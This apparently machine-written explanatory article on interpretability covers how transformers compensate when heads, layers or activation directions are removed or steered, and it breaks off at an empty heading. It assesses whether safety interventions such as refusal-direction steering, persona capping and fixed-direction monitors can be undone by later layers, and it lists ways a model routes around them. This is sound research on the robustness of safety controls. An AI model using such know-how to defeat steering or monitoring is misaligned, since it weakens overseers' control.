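# Self-repair and single-direction activation interventions in language models

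## What it means to intervene on one direction

Activation steering methods change a language model's behavior by altering its activations, the numbers it computes while turning input text into output text. They leave the model's trained weights unchanged. Many of these methods work on a single direction, a line in the space of activations that tracks a concept such as the refusal of harmful requests or the persona the model has taken on. Once researchers find such a direction, they push the activations along it, remove the activations' component along it, or just measure how far along it the activations are. Safety researchers would like to use these directions to prevent and detect unsafe behavior, often at one or a few of the network's layers.

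When an experimenter removes part of a language model, later parts often make up for some of the loss, which researchers call self-repair. The other layers also keep running when an experimenter pushes an activation along one direction, so they might partly undo the push. Whether they can depends on what a layer can do to an activation.

### The residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a running vector, called the residual stream, for each token's position. The vector starts as an embedding that depends only on the token, then passes through a stack of blocks, each containing an attention layer and an MLP (multilayer perceptron, a small feed-forward network). Papers usually call the whole block a layer too, so "layer 40" means a depth in the stack. After the last block, a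 final matrix turns the vector into a score for every possible next token. This whole process is called a forward pass. The model writes an answer one token per forward pass, adding each new token to the input for the next pass.

In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) describe attention and MLP layers as reading from the stream and writing to it. A layer reads by multiplying the stream by a matrix that picks out some part of it, and writes by adding a vector back. An attention layer has several heads that run in parallel, each moving information from one token's position to another's. An MLP works on each position separately. Layers only add to the stream, so at any depth it equals the embedding plus everything that earlier layers have added.

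Because each layer adds its output to the residual stream, layer 30 can read what layer 5 wrote without any help from the layers between. That output stays in the stream until a later layer cancels it by writing its negative. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some heads and neurons do this to free up space. The architecture therefore allows a later layer to cancel a vector that an experimenter has added, or to write back one that an experimenter has removed, but only experiments can show whether trained models do so.

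### Why a concept might be a direction

The residual stream is a list of numbers, 768 of them in the GPT-2 model and 4,096 in the Llama model that *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026) examines. Directions often seem to have a meaning, though single entries in the list rarely do.

The idea is older than transformers. In the word embeddings of earlier neural networks, the vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen" was close to "man" minus "woman", as if a single direction represented gender. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) traces the idea into current work, where the hypothesis holds that networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. In practice, a direction is a vector v of length 1, and the projection of an activation h on it is the dot product ⟨h,v⟩, which is the sum of the products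 of their corresponding entries. A large positive projection means that the concept is strongly present, a projection near zero means that it is absent, and a negative one means, for some concepts, that the opposite is present. A single activation has projections on thousands of directions. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of an activation with large projections on "tallness", "symmetry", "peak" and perhaps "Matterhorn".

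Models probably represent more concepts than the stream has dimensions. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) states this superposition hypothesis in its usual form, that an activation is approximately a sum of a few concept directions from a set much larger than the number of dimensions. The directions in such a set cannot all be perpendicular. If two unit-length directions have a dot product of 0.1, pushing the activation by 10 along one also moves it by 1 along the other. An intervention on one direction therefore also changes the activation along overlapping directions, slightly if the intervention is weak and possibly a lot if it is strong.

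Some concepts are not represented by a single direction. Lee and colleagues collect counterexamples, including days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle, and the numbers in two-digit addition, which lie on a spiral. They argue that a claim about a linear representation has a definite meaning only for a stated model, layer, feature and set of inputs. They also distinguish two claims that the literature tends to conflate. A simple classifier can often read a concept off a layer, but this does not show that the rest of the network uses the concept to produce the output. Showing that requires changing the representation and observing the effect on the output. Readable information is enough for monitoring, but steering requires a direction that later layers use.

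### Finding the direction

The commonest recipe is a difference of means. Take two sets of inputs that differ in the concept, record the activations at one layer, average each set, and subtract. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, did this with positive and negative adjectives in short movie reviews:

v ∝ (mean activation over positive inputs) − (mean activation over negative inputs)

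Suppose the stream had only three dimensions, and its activations averaged (5, 6, 2) on the positive inputs and (2, 2, 2) on the negative ones. The difference is (3, 4, 0), which has length 5, and dividing by 5 gives the unit vector v = (0.6, 0.8, 0). The third component is 0 because both groups have the same average in that dimension.

*From Weights to Activations* (2026) describes how this method progressed from a single pair of contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", to averages over many such pairs. The same subtraction is used for concepts that matter more to safety. For refusal, *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) subtracts the average activation over prompts that a model consistently answers from the average over prompts that it consistently refuses. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) subtracts a model's average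 activation across many role-played characters from its average activation in its default Assistant persona.

The procedure is simple, which makes the result look more objective than it is. The experimenter chooses the examples, the layer and the token positions to average over. For this reason, Yamaguchi and colleagues construct two refusal directions, one from the end of the prompt and one from the model's written reasoning. The direction v also includes any other average difference between the two groups. If the refused prompts are shorter, for example, v is partly a direction for length.

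### Three ways to change a projection

Once v is known, each intervention takes one line of arithmetic. For the activation h = (3, −1, 2) and the direction v = (0.6, 0.8, 0) from above, the projection of h onto v is 3 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.8 + 2 × 0 = 1.

Addition, which is what most people mean by steering, replaces h with

h + αv

where α sets the strength of the push and its sign. With α = 3 the activation becomes (4.8, 1.4, 2) and its projection rises from 1 to 4. A negative α pushes the other way. The number means little without a scale, so Lu and colleagues set it relative to the average length of the residual stream at the layer where they steer.

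Directional ablation removes the activation's component along v:

h − v⟨v,h⟩

Here that means subtracting 1 × v, which leaves (2.4, −1.8, 2), with a projection of 1.44 − 1.44 = 0. This removes the component along v at one depth only. The next layer can add it back, so an experimenter who wants it gone throughout the model has to repeat the operation at later layers.

A floor on the projection acts only when the projection is too low:

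h − v·min(⟨h,v⟩ − τ, 0)

Lu and colleagues use this formula for activation capping, their defense against a model's drift out of its Assistant persona. With a floor of τ = 4, the bracket is the smaller of 1 − 4 and 0, which is −3. Subtracting −3v adds 3v, so the activation again becomes (4.8, 1.4, 2). Its projection is exactly 4 because v has length 1. Replacing min with max makes τ a ceiling instead of a floor.

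On this vector, the addition and the floor give the same result. They differ on an activation that already has plenty of the concept, such as (3, 4, 2), whose projection is 5. Adding 3v raises that projection to 8, which may be well outside the range the model produces on its own. Ablation removes all 5 and leaves (0, 0, 2). The floor does nothing, since 5 is above 4. A floor is attractive as a permanent safeguard because it leaves ordinary activations unchanged.

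*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) gives a formula that covers all of these interventions: h + (new projection − old projection)v. The paper takes the new projection from a run of the model on a different input. Setting it to zero instead gives directional ablation, and setting it to the larger of the old projection and τ gives the floor. All of these interventions leave the part of h perpendicular to v unchanged, including any information it contains about the concept.

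An intervention also requires choosing where to apply the change. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) adds αv at layer 40, at every token position. The stated reason for using that layer is that half the network still lies ahead for the push to act on. This is sensible because a push can alter the output only through the computation that follows it, but any compensation would also have to take place in that half of the network.

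### Monitors and SAE latents

A fixed-direction monitor computes ⟨h,v⟩ and compares it with a threshold or tracks it over time, as Lu and colleagues do when they follow the projection on the Assistant Axis across the turns of a conversation. The monitor doesn't change the activation passed to the next layer. Later layers in the same forward pass therefore have no change to compensate for, and any failure of the monitor must have another cause.

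A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller network that learns a whole dictionary of directions from a model's activations, without labels or two contrasting groups. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard form. An encoder turns an activation x into a long list of non-negative numbers, f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc). The function σ and a training penalty keep nearly all of these numbers at zero. A decoder then approximately rebuilds x as W_dec f + b_dec. Each column of W_dec is a direction in activation space, and the matching entry of f is the amount of that direction in x. Each such learned feature is called an SAE latent. The SAEs in *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* have about 32,000 latents each, about 43 times the number of dimensions in GPT-2's stream and 8 times the number in Llama's.

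A latent's decoder direction can replace v in any of the formulas. *BLOCK-EM* (Ustaomeroglu and Qu, 2026) steers by adding a multiple of this direction to the stream. Switching a latent off differs slightly from directional ablation, because the usual method subtracts only the latent's own contribution, which is its activation times its decoder direction. If the SAE assigns the latent an activation of 0.7 where the projection is 1, 0.3 remains along that direction.

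### Removing a component and removing a direction

Most of the evidence on self-repair comes from experiments that remove a whole component, either an attention head or a layer. The experimenter replaces the component's output with zeros, its average over many inputs, or its output on some other input. Most of the defenses at issue instead remove or adjust a direction in the model's activations. The two kinds of intervention are easy to confuse because "ablation" is used for both.

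Removing a head and removing a direction have different effects, as the example above shows. Suppose that h = (3, −1, 2) is the sum of one head's output, (1, 1, 1), and everything else, (2, −2, 1). The head contributes 1.4 to the projection on v, and the rest contributes −0.4. Removing the head leaves (2, −2, 1), whose projection on v is −0.4. It also removes what the head wrote in the third dimension, which had nothing to do with the concept. Removing the direction leaves (2.4, −1.8, 2). This removes every earlier component's contribution along v, including those that opposed the head, and leaves the rest of h unchanged.

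When a later layer responds to the loss of the head, it may be responding to the loss of any part of the head's output. Ablating v might not trigger that response, and it might trigger others, because it removes what many sources write along v. Evidence of self-repair after ablating components is a reason to worry that ablating a direction also triggers self-repair, but it doesn't establish whether this happens.

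Makelov and colleagues mention in a footnote two reasons why overwriting a feature along v could leave a model's predictions unchanged: the model may also represent the feature elsewhere, or normally inactive backup components may switch on. People describe both as the model "routing around" the intervention, and they use the phrase for at least two other things. For any defense that acts on one direction at a few layers, the question is whether the rest of the model can restore the suppressed behavior, and the answer may differ for each of the four. In compensation within one forward pass, later layers respond to the altered activation, with their weights unchanged, and restore part of the lost effect before the model produces the next token. In recovery over generated text, the intervention changes what the model writes at first, but the model returns to its original behavior some tokens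 later, as its own words become part of its input. In incomplete coverage, nothing responds to the intervention, because the behavior also depended on other directions or layers from the start. In learned rerouting, further training changes the weights so that the behavior comes to rely on features that the fixed intervention does not touch.

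## Self-repair after an attention head or layer is removed

Of these four possibilities, compensation within a single forward pass has the longest experimental record. Researchers detect it by removing a head or layer and comparing the resulting drop in the output with what that component had been contributing. If the drop is smaller than the contribution, later parts of the network have made up the difference.

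### Direct and total effect

A token's logit is the model's score for it as the next token. If one token's logit is 1 higher than another's, the model gives it about 2.7 times the probability. As long as the model's final rescaling of the residual stream stays fixed, a logit is the sum of contributions from everything that has written to the stream, because the final matrix is linear.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, distinguish two effects of changing a component. The direct effect is the change in a logit when every other component keeps its original output. The total effect is the change when later components recompute their outputs from the altered stream. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure self-repair as the gap between them:

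self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

Δlogit is the total change in the logit of the correct next token, and ΔDE is the change in the ablated component's own contribution to that logit.

Suppose the correct token has a logit of 12. Head A contributes 2 of this, a later head B contributes 0.5, a later MLP contributes −1, and everything else contributes 10.5. If head A were removed and the other contributions stayed the same, the logit would fall to 10. If B's contribution instead rises to 1.1 and the MLP's changes from −1 to −0.6, the logit is 11, so Δlogit is −1, ΔDE is −2, and self-repair is −1 − (−2) = 1. This restores half of the loss, with 0.6 coming from B adding more and 0.4 from the MLP subtracting less. Both kinds of response occur in real models.

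The formula can also give a value larger than the full loss. If the logit ended at 12.5, self-repair would be 2.5 and the model would do better without head A than with it. If later layers depended on A's output and the logit fell to 9, self-repair would be −1, a negative value that Rushing and Nanda treat as downstream breakage.

### Zero, mean and resample ablation

Zero ablation replaces a component's output with zeros. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found in *Interpretability in the Wild* that this gave noisy results, perhaps because later components rely on the average output as a constant. They instead used mean ablation, which substitutes the component's average output over a reference set of inputs. This removes only the information that varies across the set. Resample ablation substitutes the component's output on a different input, so later layers receive a realistic vector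 with the wrong information in it. The result depends on which input the experimenter draws, so McGrath and colleagues drew 15.

These methods remove different amounts of signal. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) places them on one scale for a task in which a model judges statements true or false. A component's normal activation is 1, an activation with no information about the verdict is 0, and the component's activation on a matching statement with the opposite truth value is −1. Zero and mean ablation fall at different points on the scale for different prompts, so repair figures from different kinds of ablation are hard to compare.

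### Backup heads in GPT-2 Small

Wang and colleagues found self-repair while studying how GPT-2 Small, a model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads, completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the name that isn't the subject of the last clause. They scored the model by subtracting the wrong name's logit from the right name's. The score averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences, and the right name had the higher logit in 99.3% of them.

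Three heads in the later layers contributed most to this score. They attend to the right name and copy it to the output, so Wang and colleagues called them name mover heads. To check that they had found all the heads of this kind, the researchers removed the three together, and the score fell by only 5%. Other heads, which had previously contributed little, now contributed most of the score, and the researchers labeled eight of them backup name mover heads. Two other heads, which normally push the right name's logit down, pushed it down less, and one of them began to push it up.

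Of the eight backup heads, four behave much like the original name movers, two copy both names about equally, and two attend mainly to the wrong name. Wang and colleagues describe the cutoff for counting a head as a backup as arbitrary. They guessed that the backups were caused by dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network and so favors networks that still work when parts are missing.

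Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, repeated the removal on their own prompts. The score fell from 2.57 to 2.29, while the backups' combined direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. They then removed the name movers again but held the eight backups at their original outputs, which lowered the score by a further 0.57. The backups therefore cause part of the repair. This further loss is about half of the 1.11 that the backups had added, so other components probably make up some of the difference when the backups are held fixed.

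The response also depends on which heads are removed. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the original heads in depth and in the damage caused by their removal. Removing these sets did not trigger the documented backup heads, as it would have if the backups reacted to disturbance in general.

### The Hydra effect

The 5% drop was measured on one kind of sentence in a small model. McGrath and colleagues looked for the same effect in a model with 7 billion parameters and 32 layers, from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. Their 1,209 prompts asked for facts, such as the sport the baseball player Honus Wagner played. They ablated whole layers one at a time and recorded every layer's direct effect on the model's top answer before and after each ablation.

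"The Hydra Effect" found that, for most layers and prompts, the total effect of removing a layer was smaller than the layer's direct effect. The researchers had expected it to be at least as large, since removing a layer should also damage whatever depends on it. In their worked examples, attention layer 20 contributed much more to the answer after an earlier attention layer was removed, while the other attention layers hardly changed. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when it loses one. Some late MLP layers that normally lower the logit of the top answer also lowered it less after the ablation.

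Together the two responses restored about 70% of the lost logit at the middle layers, where they were strongest. At attention layer 23, a linear fit between the layer's direct effect and the compensation for its loss explained 92% of the variance. Almost all of the compensation at that depth came from MLPs subtracting less, whereas attention layers contributed a larger share when earlier layers were ablated. The slope of the fit was below 1 for every layer past the 13th, so compensation was incomplete on average.

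This model was trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be the general explanation for self-repair. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training updates might occasionally break a component, which would favor networks that still work when any one component fails, but they did not test this.

### Single heads on ordinary text

Rushing and Nanda resample-ablated single heads, a smaller intervention than removing a whole attention layer, and used broader text than prompts about names and facts. They tested models from Pythia-160M to Llama-7B on The Pile, a large text collection used to train the Pythia models. For the smaller models they used a million tokens. Most heads matter on few tokens, so they measured repair for each head on the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest.

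Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in many later-layer heads in every model family they tried. On average the repair was partial, as in the earlier studies. It was also very noisy, unlike the near-linear relation that McGrath and colleagues saw at layer 23. For a single head in Pythia-410M, removing a direct effect of a given size might lower the logit by that full amount on one token and hardly at all on another. On some tokens the repair was larger than the original contribution, so removing the head improved the prediction. One head with substantial direct effects showed no clear relation between their size and the change in the logit. Rushing and Nanda concluded that no single mechanism or simple rule was likely to explain all this. Ahmad and colleagues disagree, and propose that the response is proportional to the amount of signal removed.

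### Rescaling before the output

Some of the repair involves no attention head or MLP at all. The Pythia models run each block's attention and MLP side by side, so no head or MLP reads what a last-layer head writes. Removing such a head should lower the logit by exactly its direct effect, yet Rushing and Nanda often found a smaller fall. The cause is the model's final normalization, called LayerNorm in Pythia and GPT-2. Before the final matrix, it divides the residual stream by a number S that is proportional to the length of the vector. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, so the divisor falls to a smaller number S′ and everything left in the stream counts for more. For a last-layer head,

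Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × ΔDE

Suppose a correct token has a logit of 12, removing a head lowers that logit by 0.5 before rescaling, and S/S′ is 1.02. The first term is then 0.02 × 12 = 0.24 and the second is 1.02 × (−0.5) = −0.51. The logit falls by 0.27 instead of 0.5, so a 2% change in scale repairs nearly half of the loss.

This repair helps the correct token less than the increase in its logit suggests, because the same factor multiplies every other token's logit. If the next-highest logit is 2, the rescaling widens the correct token's lead by 0.2, but if it is 11, the lead widens by only 0.02. Rescaling alone cannot return an answer to first place after the removal has displaced it, because multiplying all the logits by one factor doesn't change their order.

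How often S exceeds S′ depends on the type of ablation. For one last-layer head in Pythia-160M, S was larger on 91% of the selected tokens with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. Zero ablation can shrink the residual stream's norm so much that the correct logit rises even though a helpful head was removed.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling restores about 30% of a head's direct effect, averaged over many layers. The estimate is rough because the rescaling term was larger than the direct effect on many tokens, and they capped each token's percentage between 0 and 100 to keep those tokens from dominating the average. They note that the 30% could also mean that rescaling is larger than the direct effect in 30% of cases.

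In later measurements, rescaling by normalization accounts for less of the self-repair. When Gong and colleagues kept the normalization fixed in GPT-2 Small, the backup heads still showed about 80% of their usual growth in importance. In four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5% of the responses they audited to rescaling. However, they only set one or two neurons to values from a closely matched statement, which probably changes the length of the residual stream vector much less than removing a head does.

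### Erasure neurons

Rushing and Nanda traced much of the MLP response to single neurons, the units that make up an MLP layer. Suppose a head adds 1 to the correct token's logit, and a later neuron reads the head's output and subtracts 0.7, for a net effect of 0.3. Removing the head also stops the neuron's subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3, although the head's direct effect was 1. The 0.7 difference counts as self-repair, even though no other component has replaced the head's contribution. Rushing and Nanda call the neuron's normal behavior erasure and its disappearance anti-erasure. Copy suppression, in which an attention head lowers the logit of a token that earlier layers already predict, produces self-repair in a similar way.

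A few neurons often account for a large share of this repair. When Rushing and Nanda removed a head from one of Llama-7B's last layers, the most responsive neuron in the final MLP layer restored at least 10% of the head's direct effect on more than 40% of the selected tokens. But they picked the top neuron separately for each token, and with 11,008 neurons in the layer, some will have changed in the right direction by chance. They also estimate that about 40% of the layer's neurons shift a little, in directions that mostly cancel.

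The neurons that contribute to self-repair differ between prompts. When one head was removed from Pythia-160M, no neuron ranked among the top ten contributors on more than 16% of the tokens. A researcher who wanted to switch off self-repair would therefore have no small, fixed set of neurons to disable.

### The iterative inference hypothesis

A model's robustness to losing a head is surprising, because this never happens in ordinary use. Rushing and Nanda offer the iterative inference hypothesis as a speculative explanation. Under this hypothesis, each layer updates the residual stream to reduce the error in the model's prediction. For example, an early layer might write a signal that a name needs copying. The next head able to copy the name does so and marks the signal as handled. If that head is removed, the signal stays unhandled and a later head can act on it. Self-repair would then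 be a by-product of how the model normally works.

Some of their experiments fit this. In more varied text, the "backup" name movers copy names even when nothing has been removed. When the researchers gave the backups the residual stream that the name movers normally read, the backups started copying names. They also found heads that write less when their own output is already in the stream. For one such head in GPT-2 Medium, the reduction grew with the amount of its output they added.

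Other circuits do not fit this explanation well. To handle names, the model also relies on chains of heads in which each head needs the output of the one before, and such chains are hard to spread over many interchangeable layers. Rushing and Nanda also had the impression that models do not repair the loss of induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) gives reason to doubt this, since mean-ablating the five strongest induction heads in each of several models removed between 3.6% and 63.7% of the models' gain from repeated text. Much of the remaining gain may come from weaker induction heads that were already active, which would be redundancy rather than a response to the removal.

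### Larger models

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, found that larger models repaired themselves less well than smaller ones on the task of choosing between two names, even though they have more heads to spare. They tested six Pythia models trained on the same data in the same order. Removing the same number of heads from each would do unequal damage, so they removed or weakened enough of the relevant heads to eliminate about 0.8 logits of direct contribution. They then repeated the removal but kept the original outputs of the later heads that had responded most. The results are averages over 2,000 prompts, and the restored share is calculated from the first two columns of figures.

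| Pythia model | Direct contribution removed | Fall in the score | Share restored | Fall with responding heads held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 108% | 0.73 |
| 1B | 0.80 | −0.23 | 128% | 0.82 |
| 1.4B | 0.76 | −0.03 | 104% | 0.46 |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 46% | 1.77 |
| 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.56 | 32% | 0.91 |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 32% | 1.02 |

The three smallest models overcorrected slightly, so their fall is negative. The two largest restored about a third of the removed contribution. The final normalization supplied 1% to 15% of that contribution, depending on the model. Much of the difference at the ends of the range comes from copy suppression. On these prompts, the intact 410M model applies about 1.1 logits of copy suppression and the intact 12B model only 0.2, so the 12B model has less suppression to release.

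The last column suggests that large models do not simply stop compensating. When the responding heads were held fixed, the 12B model's score fell by more than the direct contribution that Gupta and colleagues had removed. When free to respond, those heads were therefore still offsetting some of the loss, while other changes in the network added to it. A net repair of 32% can thus combine larger changes in opposite directions.

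Self-repair can also occur when a component is degraded but not removed. Gupta and colleagues rounded the weights of ten heads in the 410M model to 4-bit numbers, which made the heads less accurate. The heads lost 1.70 logits of direct contribution, but the score fell by 0.54. In OPT models, with milder rounding, the share of the lost contribution that reached the output rose from 41% at 125 million parameters to 98% at 6.7 billion.

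The trend with size may not hold for other tasks. In *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, removing five induction heads hurt GPT-2 Medium and GPT-2 Large less than the other models. But five heads are a small fraction of GPT-2 Large's 720, and unlike Gupta and colleagues' experiment, this one did not match the amount of damage across models. The largest model Gupta and colleagues tested, at 12 billion parameters, is also small by current standards.

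Self-repair can also fail in a small model if enough of the right components are removed. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) found that removing thirteen selected neurons and attention channels from a network with GPT-2 Small's architecture changed the predicted token, whereas removing thirteen at random did not.

### Effects that pass through later layers

All of these repair percentages are based on a component's direct effect on the next token. Rushing and Nanda call this a strong limitation of their work. In the model that McGrath and colleagues studied, early layers had large total effects but almost no direct effect. These layers supply information for later layers to use, and measuring restored direct effect cannot show whether the network recovers that information when the early layers are removed.

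A steering push partway through the network is similar, since it acts mainly through what later layers compute. The 70% that McGrath and colleagues measured and the 32% in Pythia-12B are therefore not estimates of how much of a steering push the network would undo. None of these experiments involved steering a model and tracking its behavior over a whole answer.

If later layers always undid a third of a push, an experimenter could compensate by pushing one and a half times as hard. But with repair as variable as Rushing and Nanda found, a strength that suited the average prompt would be too weak on some prompts and too strong on others.

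## Is self-repair a reaction to damage?

Self-repair has two competing explanations. One is recruitment, in which a backup component that normally does little switches on when another component fails and takes over its function. The other is that some later components always counteract an earlier one and stop when it is removed and its signal disappears, without anything switching on. Ahmad and colleagues call these later components counterweights and argue that they explain self-repair in general.

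When an experimenter clamps or pushes a direction, fixed opposition cancels the same share of any change, large or small, so the experimenter could measure that share once and correct for it. A backup that responds only to a failure might leave small changes intact but cancel much of a large one.

### A threshold or a line

A single ablation cannot distinguish these explanations. It gives each later component's contribution at only two points, with the signal present and with it gone, and a straight line fits any two points. The predictions differ when the experimenter removes the signal gradually. A recruited backup's contribution should stay near its usual level until enough of the signal is gone, and then rise. A counterweight's contribution should rise in proportion to the amount removed, starting with the smallest reduction.

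Gong and colleagues ran a coarse version of this test on the backup heads in GPT-2 Small. As they removed more of the three name mover heads, the backup heads responded more strongly, while the responses of matched random heads stayed flat. They interpret this as recruitment. But removing heads one at a time gives only three steps, too few to distinguish a threshold from a linear increase.

They also prove that a completely dormant backup can be indistinguishable from a useless component on any score computed for each component in the intact model. A researcher has to remove something from the model to find such a backup. Counterweights are easier to find because they already push the output the wrong way in the intact model.

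### Copy suppression

The best-understood example of standing opposition is head 7 of layer 10 (10.7) in GPT-2 Small, an attention head. When the model reads "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" again because the word has just appeared. Head 10.7 attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which leaves more probability for "war". In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) named this behavior and found it in the head's weights. For 85% of the tokens in the vocabulary, attending to a token makes it one of the ten whose logits the head lowers most. When they deleted everything the head does except copy suppression, 77% of its effect on the model's predictions for ordinary web text remained.

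When the model chooses between two names, the name movers supply the prediction that head 10.7 suppresses. Removing them leaves less to suppress, so head 10.7 and a similar head in the last layer, 11.10, attend less to the correct name and lower its logit less. McDougall and colleagues summed the changes in every later head's direct contribution after the removal, and these two heads accounted for 39% of the total.

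Both heads depend on the name movers' output to direct their attention, so neither has to detect any damage. When the researchers replaced that input with activations from sentences with unrelated names, the heads attended about equally to both names. Adding larger multiples of one name mover's output to the heads' input steadily raised their attention to the right name.

By contrast, a name mover's output reduces backup heads' attention to the name it copies, so removing that output lets them attend to the name and raise its logit. This connection is also fixed in the weights, so even a backup head need not detect a failure. However, attention is not a linear function of its inputs, so the response need not be linear. It is also less clear what triggers backup heads, because most hardly changed when McDougall and colleagues removed the part of the name movers' output that directly raises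 the name's logit.

Copy suppression can add to repair only as much as it was subtracting. In GPT-2 XL, Gupta and colleagues measured 0.41 logits of copy suppression on the same task. Removing ten of the heads that retrieve the right name led to 0.97 logits of repair, of which 0.32 came from reduced copy suppression. The other heads and MLPs contributed a net 0.51, and normalization contributed the rest. When twenty or more heads were removed, the other heads and MLPs contributed at least twice as much as the suppression heads. Some of that contribution may also be reduced opposition, since it includes any MLP neurons that subtract less after the removal.

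Components that work against the right answer may arise in training because they correct overconfidence. Without the direct effect of head 10.7, GPT-2 Small goes from slightly overconfident to slightly underconfident. In the four smaller Pythia models that Gupta and colleagues tested, the right name's lead rises above its final value partway through the network and then falls, as it would if later layers were correcting an overshoot.

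### The dose axis

To test for a straight line, Ahmad and colleagues needed a signal they could reduce by chosen amounts. They gave four models (7 to 9 billion parameters each) pairs of statements, one true and one false, that differed only in the fact asserted. They measured the margin, which is how far the logits for the right verdict exceed those for the wrong one.

In each model, they found that one or two MLP neurons, which they call the core, account for much of the verdict. Setting the core to its value on the partner statement removed 53% to 57% of the margin. A neuron writes to the residual stream along one fixed direction, so changing its activation resembles steering more than removing a whole head does.

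They express the core's activation a as a dose λ:

a = m + λd

Here m is the midpoint between the neuron's activations on the two statements, and d is half the difference (presented statement minus partner). Suppose the neuron's activation is 3 on the presented statement and 1 on its partner, so m = 2 and d = 1. Then λ = 1 gives the normal activation of 3, λ = 0 gives the uninformative midpoint of 2, and λ = −1 gives the partner's activation of 1. Setting the neuron to 2.5 removes half of the signal.

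In terms of the same formula, zero ablation sets this neuron to 0, which is λ = −2, so it overshoots the value for the opposite verdict. If the two activations were 3 and 2.5, zero would be λ = −11. Mean ablation can also overshoot, depending on the pair. A reference average of 2 gives λ = 0 for activations of 3 and 1, but λ = −3 for 3 and 2.5. In the real data, mean ablation produced doses with a magnitude of up to 5.1.

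### Counterweights and relays

With the core held at a given dose, Ahmad and colleagues measured what a later component r contributed. They replaced its activation with the one it had on the partner statement, where they had dosed the core in the same way, and recorded how much of the margin this removed. A positive contribution supports the right verdict and a negative one opposes it. Between λ = 1 and λ = −1, they describe the contribution with an affine law, a straight line that need not pass through zero:

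E(λ) = own + γλ

The constant "own" is the component's contribution when the core carries no information about the verdict. The gain γ is how much of the core's signal reaches the verdict through that component. A counterweight has a negative γ. A component with a positive γ is a relay, which passes the signal on, so removing the signal from the core also removes what the relay would have passed on.

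The researchers tested 81 later directions, most of them the write directions of single MLP neurons. They chose these neurons because their output weights favor or suppress words such as "true" and "wrong". Sixty-eight directions had a gain reliably different from zero, of which 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. Another seven had gains near zero, and six narrowly missed the statistical cutoff. The split depends on how the researchers chose the directions, so it doesn't show that counterweights outnumber relays in a whole network.

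The counterweights oppose the core even before any intervention. In the intact model, one neuron in Gemma-2-9B contributed −2.1 to the margin, summed over true and false statements. At λ = −1, when the core signaled the wrong verdict, the same neuron contributed +1.1, supporting the right one. The strongest counterweight in Qwen2.5-7B went from −5.7 to −1.0 over the same range. The pretrained versions of the models, before instruction tuning, showed the same kind of response.

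To test the law, Ahmad and colleagues fitted each line at λ = 1, 0 and −1 before measuring the contributions at λ = 0.5 and −0.5. The share of variance the lines explained at these new doses (R²) ranged from 65% in Mistral to 91% in Llama.

The size of γ is also partly predictable from the weights alone. The more closely the direction in which the core writes matched the directions that a later component reads, the larger that component's gain tended to be, with rank correlations from 0.55 to 0.82 across the four models. The match does not predict the sign of γ, so it still takes an intervention to determine whether a component is a counterweight or a relay. The match also correlates with the component's contribution in the intact model about as well as it does with γ, so it does not isolate the gain.

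### How much a fixed gain compensates

Suppose a component has a direct effect of 4 logits on the right answer, and its counterweights' gains add up to −1.5. For simplicity, assume that each counterweight acts separately on the output and contributes nothing of its own.

| Dose λ | Direct effect | Counterweights | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (intact) | 4 | −1.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 2 | −0.75 | 1.25 |
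| 0 (signal removed) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 (signal reversed) | −4 | 1.5 | −2.5 |

Removing the signal causes a direct loss of 4 logits, but the counterweights stop subtracting 1.5, so the net loss is 2.5. The network has compensated for 1.5 / 4 = 37.5% of the direct loss. Removing half of the signal causes a direct loss of 2, and the counterweights subtract 0.75 less, which is again 37.5%. A relay with a gain of 1 would raise the net loss to 3.5 and lower the compensation to 12.5%.

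A recruited backup could also restore 37.5% of the 4 logits lost under full removal. This would happen if it contributed nothing until λ fell below 0.5 and its contribution then rose to 1.5 logits at λ = 0. But it would restore none of the 2 logits lost at λ = 0.5.

With fixed gains, compensation is complete only when the counterweights add up to −4. The total is then zero at every dose, so the signal had no net effect on the answer in the intact model either. If the counterweights add up to less than −4, removing the signal improves the answer. On this account, the heads whose removal slightly raised the score in the three smallest Pythia models had been lowering it on balance.

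Real gains do not add up this neatly, because counterweights also affect each other. In GPT-2 Small, head 11.10 responds to the name movers largely through head 10.7. When Ahmad and colleagues also controlled head 10.7, head 11.10's response changed from a curve to nearly a straight line and became almost four times as steep.

### How well the law holds up

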